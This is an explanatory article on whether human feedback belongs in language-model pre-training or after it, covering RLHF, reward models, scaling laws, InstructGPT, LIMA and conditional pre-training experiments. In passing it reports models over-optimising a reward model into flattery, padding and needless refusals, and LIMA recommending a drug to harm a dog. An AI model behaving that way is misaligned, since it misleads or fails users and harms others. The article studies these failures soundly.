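# Human Feedback During Pre-training or After It

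## How language models are trained and where human judgement enters

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of ordinary writing. This stage, called pre-training, is the largest, and human feedback usually comes only after it. Human feedback is human judgement of text used as a training signal, as when a person marks one answer as better than another or writes a standard for others to apply. The best-known way of using it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes towards the end of training. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed moving some of this judgement into pre-training by labelling, filtering, rewriting or adding to the text the model learns from.

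Supporters of using human feedback during pre-training claim that it should make a model better behaved than feedback introduced afterwards. They also claim that the model should reach a given ability with less data or computation. These claims need different evidence because either could hold without the other. For example, a filter that removes insults might make a model politer but slower to learn.

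### Predicting the next token

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. At each position in a document the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the token that really came next gets more probability. For a text of T tokens, the quantity to maximise is

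log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | all earlier tokens)

which is simply the log-probability of the whole text. Developers usually flip the sign, average over tokens and call the result the loss. If the model had given the right token a probability of one half, that token's loss is 0.69; at one in a hundred it is 4.6.

Proofs and insults count equally in the pre-training loss, so a model lowers its loss by predicting either one well. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text in the style of its training data. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on RLHF, gives the example prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, named Bush, added his dates in office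 and stopped.

Some human judgement already enters at this stage, because people choose the text. Lambert estimates that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they train on. The newer proposals extend that selection to standards other than whether the text is readable and informative, and some involve keeping the bad text but marking it as bad.

### Pre-training, midtraining and post-training

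*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a training sequence that most developers now follow in some form. Pre-training starts from an untrained network and takes most of the computation. Midtraining keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen data mix, with more long documents, reasoning, code and instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. The table gives token counts for the largest K2-Horizon model and for two smaller open models, whose figures come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other three.

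| Model | Pre-training | Midtraining | Post-training | Post-training share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | about 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (supervised fine-tuning only) | 1.9% |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion | 0.7% |

Some pre-training runs are larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens of general text, then 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text, then hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents.

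The Qwen3 figures also show how loose the boundaries are, since the survey describes all three steps as pre-training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) divides 20 trillion tokens of "pre-training" into 15 trillion chosen for diversity and 5 trillion chosen for quality, and another laboratory might have called the second part midtraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any intermediate phase that is shorter than pre-training, longer than fine-tuning, and still includes some general text. They call a phase with no general text continued pre-training. So a claim about feedback "during pre-training" may concern the whole run or only its last few per cent, and these are very different interventions.

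The content of the stages has also started to overlap. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, and the K2-Horizon team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training itself. Researchers can measure what an earlier stage contributed by giving every version of the model the same later stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) does this for midtraining. After identical fine-tuning, a model with 500 billion tokens of midtraining scored 3.8 percentage points higher on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified than the same model without it, and most of that gain had appeared by 100 billion tokens. Experiments on early feedback need the same control, because the model after post-training is the one that matters to users.

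Post-training combines several methods, only some of which involve human preferences. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the next-token objective to example prompts and answers, computing the loss only on the answer tokens. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model that stands in for human judges, as in RLHF, or from a program that checks whether the mathematics is right or the code runs, which is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes a general shift of computation towards verifiable rewards, but RLHF is still used. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists both kinds of reinforcement learning in the post-training of its larger model.

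### Reward models and the RLHF objective

RLHF requires a numerical score for how good an answer is, but people score answers inconsistently and are better at comparing them. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Annotators therefore see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They often use a scale from "much better" to "much worse", which developers then reduce to a win or loss. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, because annotators judge it only against the other answer.

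A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model adapted to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y, and the fitting rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

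When a reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt does not change the fit. This is tolerable in RLHF, which compares answers to the same prompt. It is more of a problem when scoring pre-training text, where each document is scored alone and a 3 should mean the same thing for a recipe as for a forum post. Ratings on a fixed scale, or a classifier for one specific fault, suit that job better than pairwise comparisons.

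With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model (the "policy", written π) to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward: take prompts from a dataset, let π answer them, and average the scores. The second is a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model π₀, and β sets its weight. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the distance moved:

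KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)], averaged over prompts and over answers that π writes

The KL divergence between the model being trained, π, and the anchor model, π₀, is zero when the two models agree. An answer that π is ten times as likely to write as π₀ contributes log 10, about 2.3. In the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, though people often describe it as the base model.

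The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. If training optimises against the reward model too hard, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse; Lambert lists padding, flattery and needless refusals among the results. The penalty also keeps the model close to whatever the earlier stages left behind, and the argument for earlier feedback relies on this. The penalty makes it hard for RLHF to introduce answers that π₀ almost never writes, or to completely remove answers that π₀ writes readily.

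Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones, measuring each probability relative to the reference model's.

RLHF also differs from pre-training in who wrote the text being judged. In RLHF, the model being trained writes the answers, so the feedback is on-policy, meaning that it addresses mistakes this model makes. Lambert notes that, for preference data, practitioners use the term a little loosely for text from the same family of models. Pre-training text comes from people and other models, so judgements of it can teach the model what good and bad writing look like but don't show which kind it would have produced itself.

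### Three degrees of human feedback

Human feedback can be more or less direct. In the most direct form, people read the text and rate it. In a less direct form, people rate a sample, and a model learns to predict their ratings and rates everything else. The reward model in RLHF works this way. In an even less direct form, people write instructions or a list of principles, and an AI system applies them without any human rating individual texts.

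The amount of text used in pre-training limits which kinds of human feedback are practical. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 420,000 years to read 15.1 trillion tokens once. People can rate a sample and check an automated rater's work, but most of the feedback has to come from a model trained on human ratings or an AI that applies a written standard. Korbak and colleagues (2023), for instance, proposed using reward scores on the training text throughout pre-training, which they called pretraining with human feedback (PHF).

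The translated text in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* is a fair example of how industry uses AI to apply a standard to training text. Because text in Indian languages was scarce, NVIDIA had a language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, translate English documents into twelve of them, with instructions to preserve facts, mathematics, code and formatting. The same model then compared each translation with its source and scored it from 0 to 100. Translations that scored 75 or above were kept, and the rest were rewritten and checked again. The twelve languages yielded about 2.5 trillion tokens, and people reviewed only samples, to improve the instructions and the checks. NVIDIA concedes that a model may favour its own translations when scoring them.

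In other cases the human judgement is hard to locate. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a classifier that finds informative pages in otherwise mediocre web text. The developers tuned it on Wikipedia entries and on labels from a language model. Wikipedia's editors and whoever instructed the labelling model contributed a little human judgement, but it concerned whether a page is informative, not whether a model should produce text like it. Much of the "quality" filtering in pre-training is similar, so there is reason to be cautious about counting it as evidence about human preferences.

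Post-training relies less on direct human judgement than the term "human feedback" suggests. Collecting human preferences is slow and expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small, and describes a six-week schedule of weekly deliveries in which the early batches lose the most data to quality problems. Many teams use AI judgements or ready-made reward models instead, and the balance between human and AI preferences in the newest models is not public. Comparing early with late feedback therefore mostly means comparing two ways of using substitutes for human judgement. Developers can also use both. The pre-training text of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* includes multiple-choice questions about moral situations, built from published collections of social norms, and NVIDIA also released the reward model it used for RLHF on the same system.

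### What it would mean to improve scaling

The efficiency claim needs a baseline for how fast models normally learn. Scaling laws supply one: they are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size and its data. The form most in use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who worked on a DeepMind model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A finite model and a finite dataset each add to that loss. A and B set the size of these additions, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b from the runs.

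With a small exponent b, each further reduction in loss takes much more data. If b were 0.3, for example, doubling the data would cut the data term by about 19%, and halving the term would take ten times the data. Chinchilla's best use of a fixed amount of computation was roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts this figure with the hundreds or thousands in recent production systems. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or some 3,000 per parameter. At that ratio the data term is already small, so better text can lower the loss only a little, although it might still let a developer stop training much sooner.

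"Improving scaling" can mean at least three things here. In the first, human judgement makes each token more useful by a constant factor. B then falls to a lower value B′, and D tokens of the improved text are as useful as kD ordinary tokens, where k = (B/B′)^(1/b) is the data multiplier. Because k does not depend on D, the proportional saving is the same in a small experiment as in a full-sized run.

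A saving that grows with scale would instead mean a larger exponent. If b rises to b′ while B stays the same, the multiplier becomes D^(b′/b − 1), which increases with the number of tokens, D. This would be a much bigger discovery, but small experiments would understate it. They would also have trouble detecting it, because a smaller B and a larger b look the same at a single scale. Telling the two apart requires runs at several sizes, preferably far apart.

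Both readings hold only if L measures the same thing before and after the intervention, and filtering can change what it measures. Removing difficult documents from a corpus lowers the loss on the remaining text because that text is easier to predict, even if the model is no better. A fair comparison tests both models on the same held-out text or benchmark.

The last option is to plot something other than loss, such as benchmark scores. *ZGCM-1* (2026) tracks 54 checkpoints of one model through 4.19 trillion tokens of pre-training. By 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the last 1.7 trillion added 2.58 points. For the behavioural claim, the natural curve is the rate of unwanted output (insults, leaked personal details, insecure code) against training tokens. The scaling law doesn't predict this rate, which could rise, fall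 or stay flat during ordinary pre-training while the loss falls smoothly. A method that lowers the rate may leave B and b unchanged, or may even raise B by discarding text that taught the model something useful.

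## The case for adding human feedback after pre-training

Supporters of adding human feedback after pre-training argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, along with many ways of writing that nobody wants from an assistant. A base model can already produce both a patient explanation and a rude forum reply, so they think a fairly small amount of feedback is enough to make it usually produce the patient explanation. The feedback is also on-policy, meaning it is given on the model's own outputs, so it targets the model's own mistakes. And developers who change their minds about what good behaviour is can go back to the base model and repeat only the later, cheaper stages.

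### InstructGPT

Much of the early evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help teach GPT-3, a base model in several sizes up to 175 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some their own, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these comparisons. The reinforcement learning that followed used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

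The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The kind of data mattered too. The contractors preferred InstructGPT nearly four times out of five to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples from either of two public collections of language tasks.

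The 1.3-billion result measures whether the model does what the user wanted, and is weak evidence of how much knowledge it has. For example, when asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote a story. This fits the view of supporters of late feedback, who hold that the base model already had the ability and only needed to learn to use it on request.

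The results on unwanted behaviour were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had told the contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, so the feedback had mostly taught the model to comply.

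Feedback on the model's own output helped reduce made-up information. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A detail that isn't in the source article is an error in a summary, even if the same sentence would be fine elsewhere, so someone rating web pages one at a time could not notice the error.

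The same loop can introduce faults as well as remove them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model accepted false premises because few training prompts contained them, and that it hedged so much partly because they had instructed the contractors to reward humility. They expected that a round of prompts designed to expose these faults would greatly reduce both. Developers can run such rounds by collecting new comparisons on the latest model, fitting a new reward model and training again, although in this project most comparisons came from the earlier, supervised model.

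The late stages also took much less computation to repeat. GPT-3's pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60, so a developer could have run both about 56 times with the computation used to pre-train GPT-3 once. This comparison leaves out the contractors' pay, and the gap has probably narrowed as laboratories have put more computation into reinforcement learning. It still affects whose values a model can have. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that different groups might fine-tune models to their own preferences, which they could hardly afford to do if each group had to pre-train its own model.

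### Mixing pre-training text into RLHF

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some things. Scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension, SQuAD and DROP, on the common-sense test HellaSwag, and on translation from French to English. Researchers call a loss of this kind an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by adding a third term to the RLHF objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)], with z drawn from the pre-training text

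The new term is the ordinary pre-training objective, and γ sets its weight. While the model trains to raise its reward model score, it also keeps training to predict a sample of its original pre-training text. With this term, InstructGPT recovered much of the performance it had lost and passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before.

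The researchers also tried raising β to keep the model closer to its starting point. This greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP, probably because the KL penalty only compares the two models on answers to the RLHF prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't exercise.

InstructGPT, the standard example of adding human feedback after pre-training, already mixed the two stages by including pre-training text in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also proposed combining their method with filtering of the pre-training data, so they treated the two as compatible.

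### How much post-training has to teach

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a stronger version of the case a year later in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which of its many formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

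People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 test prompts. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% of the time, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The last figure doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because LIMA and DaVinci003 also had different base models. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is cleaner because it had the same base model as LIMA. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 automatically generated examples, and people still tended to prefer LIMA. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the examples for quality raised ChatGPT's rating of the answers by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve it.

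LIMA did use human judgement, concentrated in the choice of its training examples. For instance, the Stack Exchange answers had to have at least 10 net votes, and the researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand. But LIMA had little training in refusing harmful requests, which only 13 of the examples dealt with. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user described slipping something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a drug. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

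The main challenge to the hypothesis has come from tasks with right answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law. In mathematics and multi-step reasoning, formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling.

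They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using Zhou and colleagues' judging prompt, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. A judge that goes by general impression may choose a chatty wrong answer over a terse correct one, so this result weakens the original evidence as well as the hypothesis.

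However, Raghavendra and colleagues found that the better base models stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning, and that larger models gained more from extra examples. Pre-training still determined much of what fine-tuning could achieve.

Part of the dispute is about what it means for a base model to "have" an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the word with a measurable quantity, the length of the program needed to get a given performance out of the model. The post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B needed far shorter programs than the base versions to reach the same strong performance. By this definition, a base model may have an ability that still takes a lot of work to bring out, which would explain why Raghavendra and colleagues needed thousands of examples.

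*Represented but misread* (2026) used causal interventions at several checkpoints and reports that post-training changes models more deeply than earlier comparisons of their internal representations had suggested. The changes to how the models represented a text were shallow, as those comparisons had implied, but post-training also altered weights in the early layers. This changed how the models drew on the text when processing a question, which affected the quality of their judgements.

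The evidence on human feedback best supports a narrower form of the hypothesis. A few hundred good examples can set the tone and layout of an assistant's answers, but they don't teach it much mathematics, and LIMA's results on malicious prompts suggest that they don't make it reliably safe either.

### Getting more from each human comparison

RLHF needs many more judgements than LIMA did, and they are expensive. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reduced the number needed by giving the reward model an extra stage of training, called preference model pre-training. After ordinary pre-training, a language model trains on millions of public judgements about which of two texts people favoured, then on a small set of purpose-made comparisons. Despite its name, the method belongs to the case for late feedback, because the assistant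 itself doesn't go through the extra stage.

The public judgements came from three places. Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers with different numbers of votes, Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comments, and Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs in which an editor had undone suspected vandalism. Training minimised the sum of two losses:

log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)) + the next-token loss on the good text

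The first part is the usual reward-model loss, which shrinks as the good text's score rises above the bad text's. It worked poorly alone, and with enough fine-tuning data the reward model was worse than one that had skipped the stage. The researchers suspected the model had learned trivial cues such as length. Also training the model to predict the good text solved the problem.

The format of the comparisons mattered almost as much. Where answer A had beaten answer B, Askell and colleagues replaced the pair with two others: A labeled "good" should outscore A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" should outscore B labeled "good". The model trained on these new pairs was about 5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original rankings after fine-tuning on 500 comparisons, and about 2 points more accurate after 5,000. They think a forum's exact ranking may conflict with the preferences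 the model has to learn later, so the model must first unlearn it.

The extra stage helped most when later comparisons were scarce. With 500 comparisons, it clearly improved models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to benefit smaller ones. With 5,000, it still improved the large models, but by less.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idea with about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, to see whether reward models follow scaling laws. Results varied by type of test. With more training, models of every size got steadily better at detecting answers that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. For mathematics, code and factual questions, only the largest model improved consistently. On tests of subjective preference, where people or GPT-4 had picked the answer they liked better, more forum data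 brought no lasting improvement at any size.

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy, with and without the forum stage, after fine-tuning on one set of about 7,000 comparisons and another of about 800,000.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 7,000, after forum stage | 800,000 comparisons | 800,000, after forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (RewardBench) | 88.0 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
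| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 |
| Users' choices (Chatbot Arena) | 63.3 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7 | 74.0 | 62.9 | 63.8 |

On the first two tests, the smaller set with the forum stage did better than the larger set without it. The two sets differ in content as well as size, as the harmlessness scores show, so the comparison isn't an exact measure of the labour saved. The forum stage's gains on users' choices and harmlessness were slight, and it slightly lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's harmlessness score when the larger set followed.

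Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to taste. Early in training, their reward model relied heavily on length. It was right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. This reliance gradually faded, but some of the judges the model was tested against still favoured longer answers. Correcting for style improved the largest model's results, but they still didn't improve with more data. Public votes can therefore replace much of the paid labelling used to judge whether an answer is sound, but developers still seem to need judgements collected specifically for questions of taste and harm.

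### A cost in human-likeness

Post-training also seems to remove some of the base model's ability to predict what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model gave to what the participants did, which is the pre-training loss applied to people's choices. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted these choices better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison.

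The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason (by convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect). But it has been growing. For Qwen's instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Post-trained models are more predictable than people, but that can't fully explain the gap, because their most likely response also matched the participants' less often.

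This is a loss for someone simulating patients or voters, who wants the model to make human errors, but not for someone who wants help with a tax return. It also counts against the idea that feedback after pre-training only selects among behaviours and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

The aims of post-training may be more to blame for this problem than its timing. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict participants' responses. On experiments outside its training data, it matched people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. Moving feedback into pre-training might not avoid the problem, since a corpus selected for sound reasoning would contain fewer of the mistakes people make.

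## The case for labelling pre-training text with human preferences

Developers can use human judgement in pre-training without removing the text people dislike. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed keeping that text and labelling it as bad. The model still learns from insults, leaked addresses and untidy code, but developers can later ask it for text without them. The researchers compared several versions of pretraining with human feedback against standard pre-training and against feedback introduced late. Models that had feedback throughout produced much less unwanted text, so the researchers concluded that human preferences should enter training from the start.

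They argued against waiting until fine-tuning because large language models tend to retain what they learned in pre-training when they later learn something else. A model that has learned to write insults may therefore keep some of that tendency after fine-tuning. Earlier studies had found that larger models retain more, so the problem could get worse as models grow. When discussing the paper online, the researchers called this the fresh start hypothesis, meaning that it is easier to learn good behaviour than to forget bad behaviour. They conceded that they had no strong evidence for it and didn't know whether models would retain old behaviour as strongly when later training directly rewards forgetting it.

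Filtering out the bad text would avoid the need to make the model forget it later, but it can discard much of the training data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.2 from C4, a large web corpus, left 85% of the documents. A threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Korbak and colleagues add that less varied training text can make a model less robust and strengthen its social biases. They wanted human preferences to shape pre-training without removing the offending text from the corpus.

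### Five ways to use the scores

All five objectives tested start with a function R that scores each segment of a document, giving higher scores to text people would prefer. A segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code. For a document with segments s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, standard pre-training maximises log p(document), the sum of the segments' log-probabilities.

Filtering uses the same objective but ignores low-scoring documents:

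maximise log p(document) if the average of R(s₁), …, R(sₙ) is above a threshold t; otherwise the document counts for nothing

The researchers later explained that they had kept the best-scoring 25% of documents. Because they fixed the total number of training tokens, the model read these documents about four times.

Conditional training keeps every document and puts a control token cᵢ, meaning "good" or "bad", before each segment:

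maximise log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ), where cᵢ is "good" if R(sᵢ) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise

The developer trains the model on the marked text with ordinary next-token prediction, then prompts it with the "good" token to get good text. Marking each segment worked substantially better than marking whole documents.

Unlikelihood training treats good segments as usual and pushes down the probability of every token in the bad ones:

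for segments above t, maximise log p(sᵢ | all earlier segments)

for the rest, maximise α · Σ log(1 − p(token | everything before it)), summed over the segment's tokens

The number α sets the strength of the push. One difficulty is that most words in an insult are harmless, and the model needs them for other text.

The other two objectives come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) learns more from segments with higher scores:

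maximise Σ exp(R(sᵢ)/β) · log p(sᵢ | all earlier segments)

A smaller β makes the weights differ more. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) replaces the score with the difference between the score and what the model expected. At each token the model makes an estimate, V, of the score the segment will get, and training maximises

α · Σ exp((R(sᵢ) − V)/β) · log p(token | everything before it) − (1 − α) · Σ (V − R(sᵢ))²

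The second term trains V to predict the score, and α here balances the two terms. AWR should give a polite reply more weight in an abusive thread than in an encyclopedia, because V would predict a lower score in the thread.

### Conditional training on a short document

The sentences and probabilities below are invented, but 0.00056 is the threshold the researchers used for toxicity. Any sentence with a higher probability of being toxic gets the "bad" token.

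| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Control token before it |
|---|---|---|
| The council met on Tuesday to discuss the bus lane. | 0.0004 | good |
| Most of the people there were over sixty. | 0.0009 | bad |
| One of them called the chairman a brainless idiot. | 0.95 | bad |
| The council will vote next month. | 0.0005 | good |

The model reads the whole document, including the control tokens. It learns from the third sentence as it would in standard pre-training, but also learns that insults follow "bad" and almost never follow "good". To generate prose, the researchers gave the model the "good" token and set the probability of both control tokens to zero, so the model couldn't switch to "bad" partway through. For code, they blocked only "bad", let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted these tokens afterwards. They also left a random 1% of training sentences unmarked,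 which made the model slightly better at ordinary text.

The second sentence shows how strict the threshold was. The researchers told readers who asked about it that they had tended to label only about the safest 5% of sentences "good", so "bad" covered most ordinary writing as well as the insults. They had not systematically compared the model's abilities under the two tokens, so it is unclear how much useful knowledge the model associated mainly with "bad".

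Conditional training is older than its use with human preferences. *CTRL* (2019) describes a model trained on raw text with control codes placed in front, so that it learns p(x | c), the probability of a text x given a code c. The codes could specify style, content or a task. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) reports that CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 GB of text. It also notes two drawbacks of the approach: developers have to build a dataset with the features they want, and the finished model responds only to the codes in that dataset. Developers who label text by human preference may therefore have to relabel it and train again if they change their minds about what counts as good.

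A second forerunner, from reinforcement learning, is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which trained a model on sequences of rewards, situations and actions. Given a high target reward, the model produced actions to match. Poor attempts were useful training data because their rewards marked them as poor. On Atari games and other standard tasks, the model matched or outperformed leading offline reinforcement learning methods that did not build a model of their environment.

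The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies trajectory stitching as the central limitation of this approach. Stitching means combining the good parts of several mediocre attempts into one better than any of them. A language model trained on labelled text may have a similar problem. It learns to imitate the best writing in the corpus, but it doesn't learn from the labels how to improve on that writing.

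### The experiment

Korbak and colleagues gave every model the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They trained each one on 3.32 billion tokens, about the compute-optimal amount for that size under the Chinchilla scaling law. The experiment covered three tasks, each with an automatic scorer.

| Task | Training text | Scorer | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
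| Avoiding toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a varied public corpus | Detoxify, a classifier trained on human ratings of comments | Probability that the text is toxic |
| Avoiding personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, which combines fixed patterns with a model that recognises names | Items found per character |
| Following Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, which checks code against the PEP 8 style guide | Breaches per character |

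The tasks draw on human judgement in different ways. Detoxify was trained on people's ratings, while PEP 8 is a written standard that a program can check code against. Scrubadub is a cruder substitute for human preferences because it flags the names of people, places and organisations as well as phone numbers and passwords. A sentence about Marie Curie in Paris could therefore count as leaking personal information.

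To measure unwanted behaviour, the researchers had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and averaged the texts' scores. To measure ability, they estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the kind of text GPT-3 writes. For Python they used Codex, an OpenAI model for code, instead of GPT-3. They acknowledged that this measure favours models trained in the standard way, as GPT-3 was, so they also ran several benchmarks.

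### Less unwanted text, with a cost on code

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 under standard pre-training to 0.0011. The score was still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered it further. No other feedback objective beat conditional training on both unwanted text and KL divergence in any of the three tasks. Filtering came closest and produced the tidiest Python, but it had the highest KL divergence on the personal information and code tasks.

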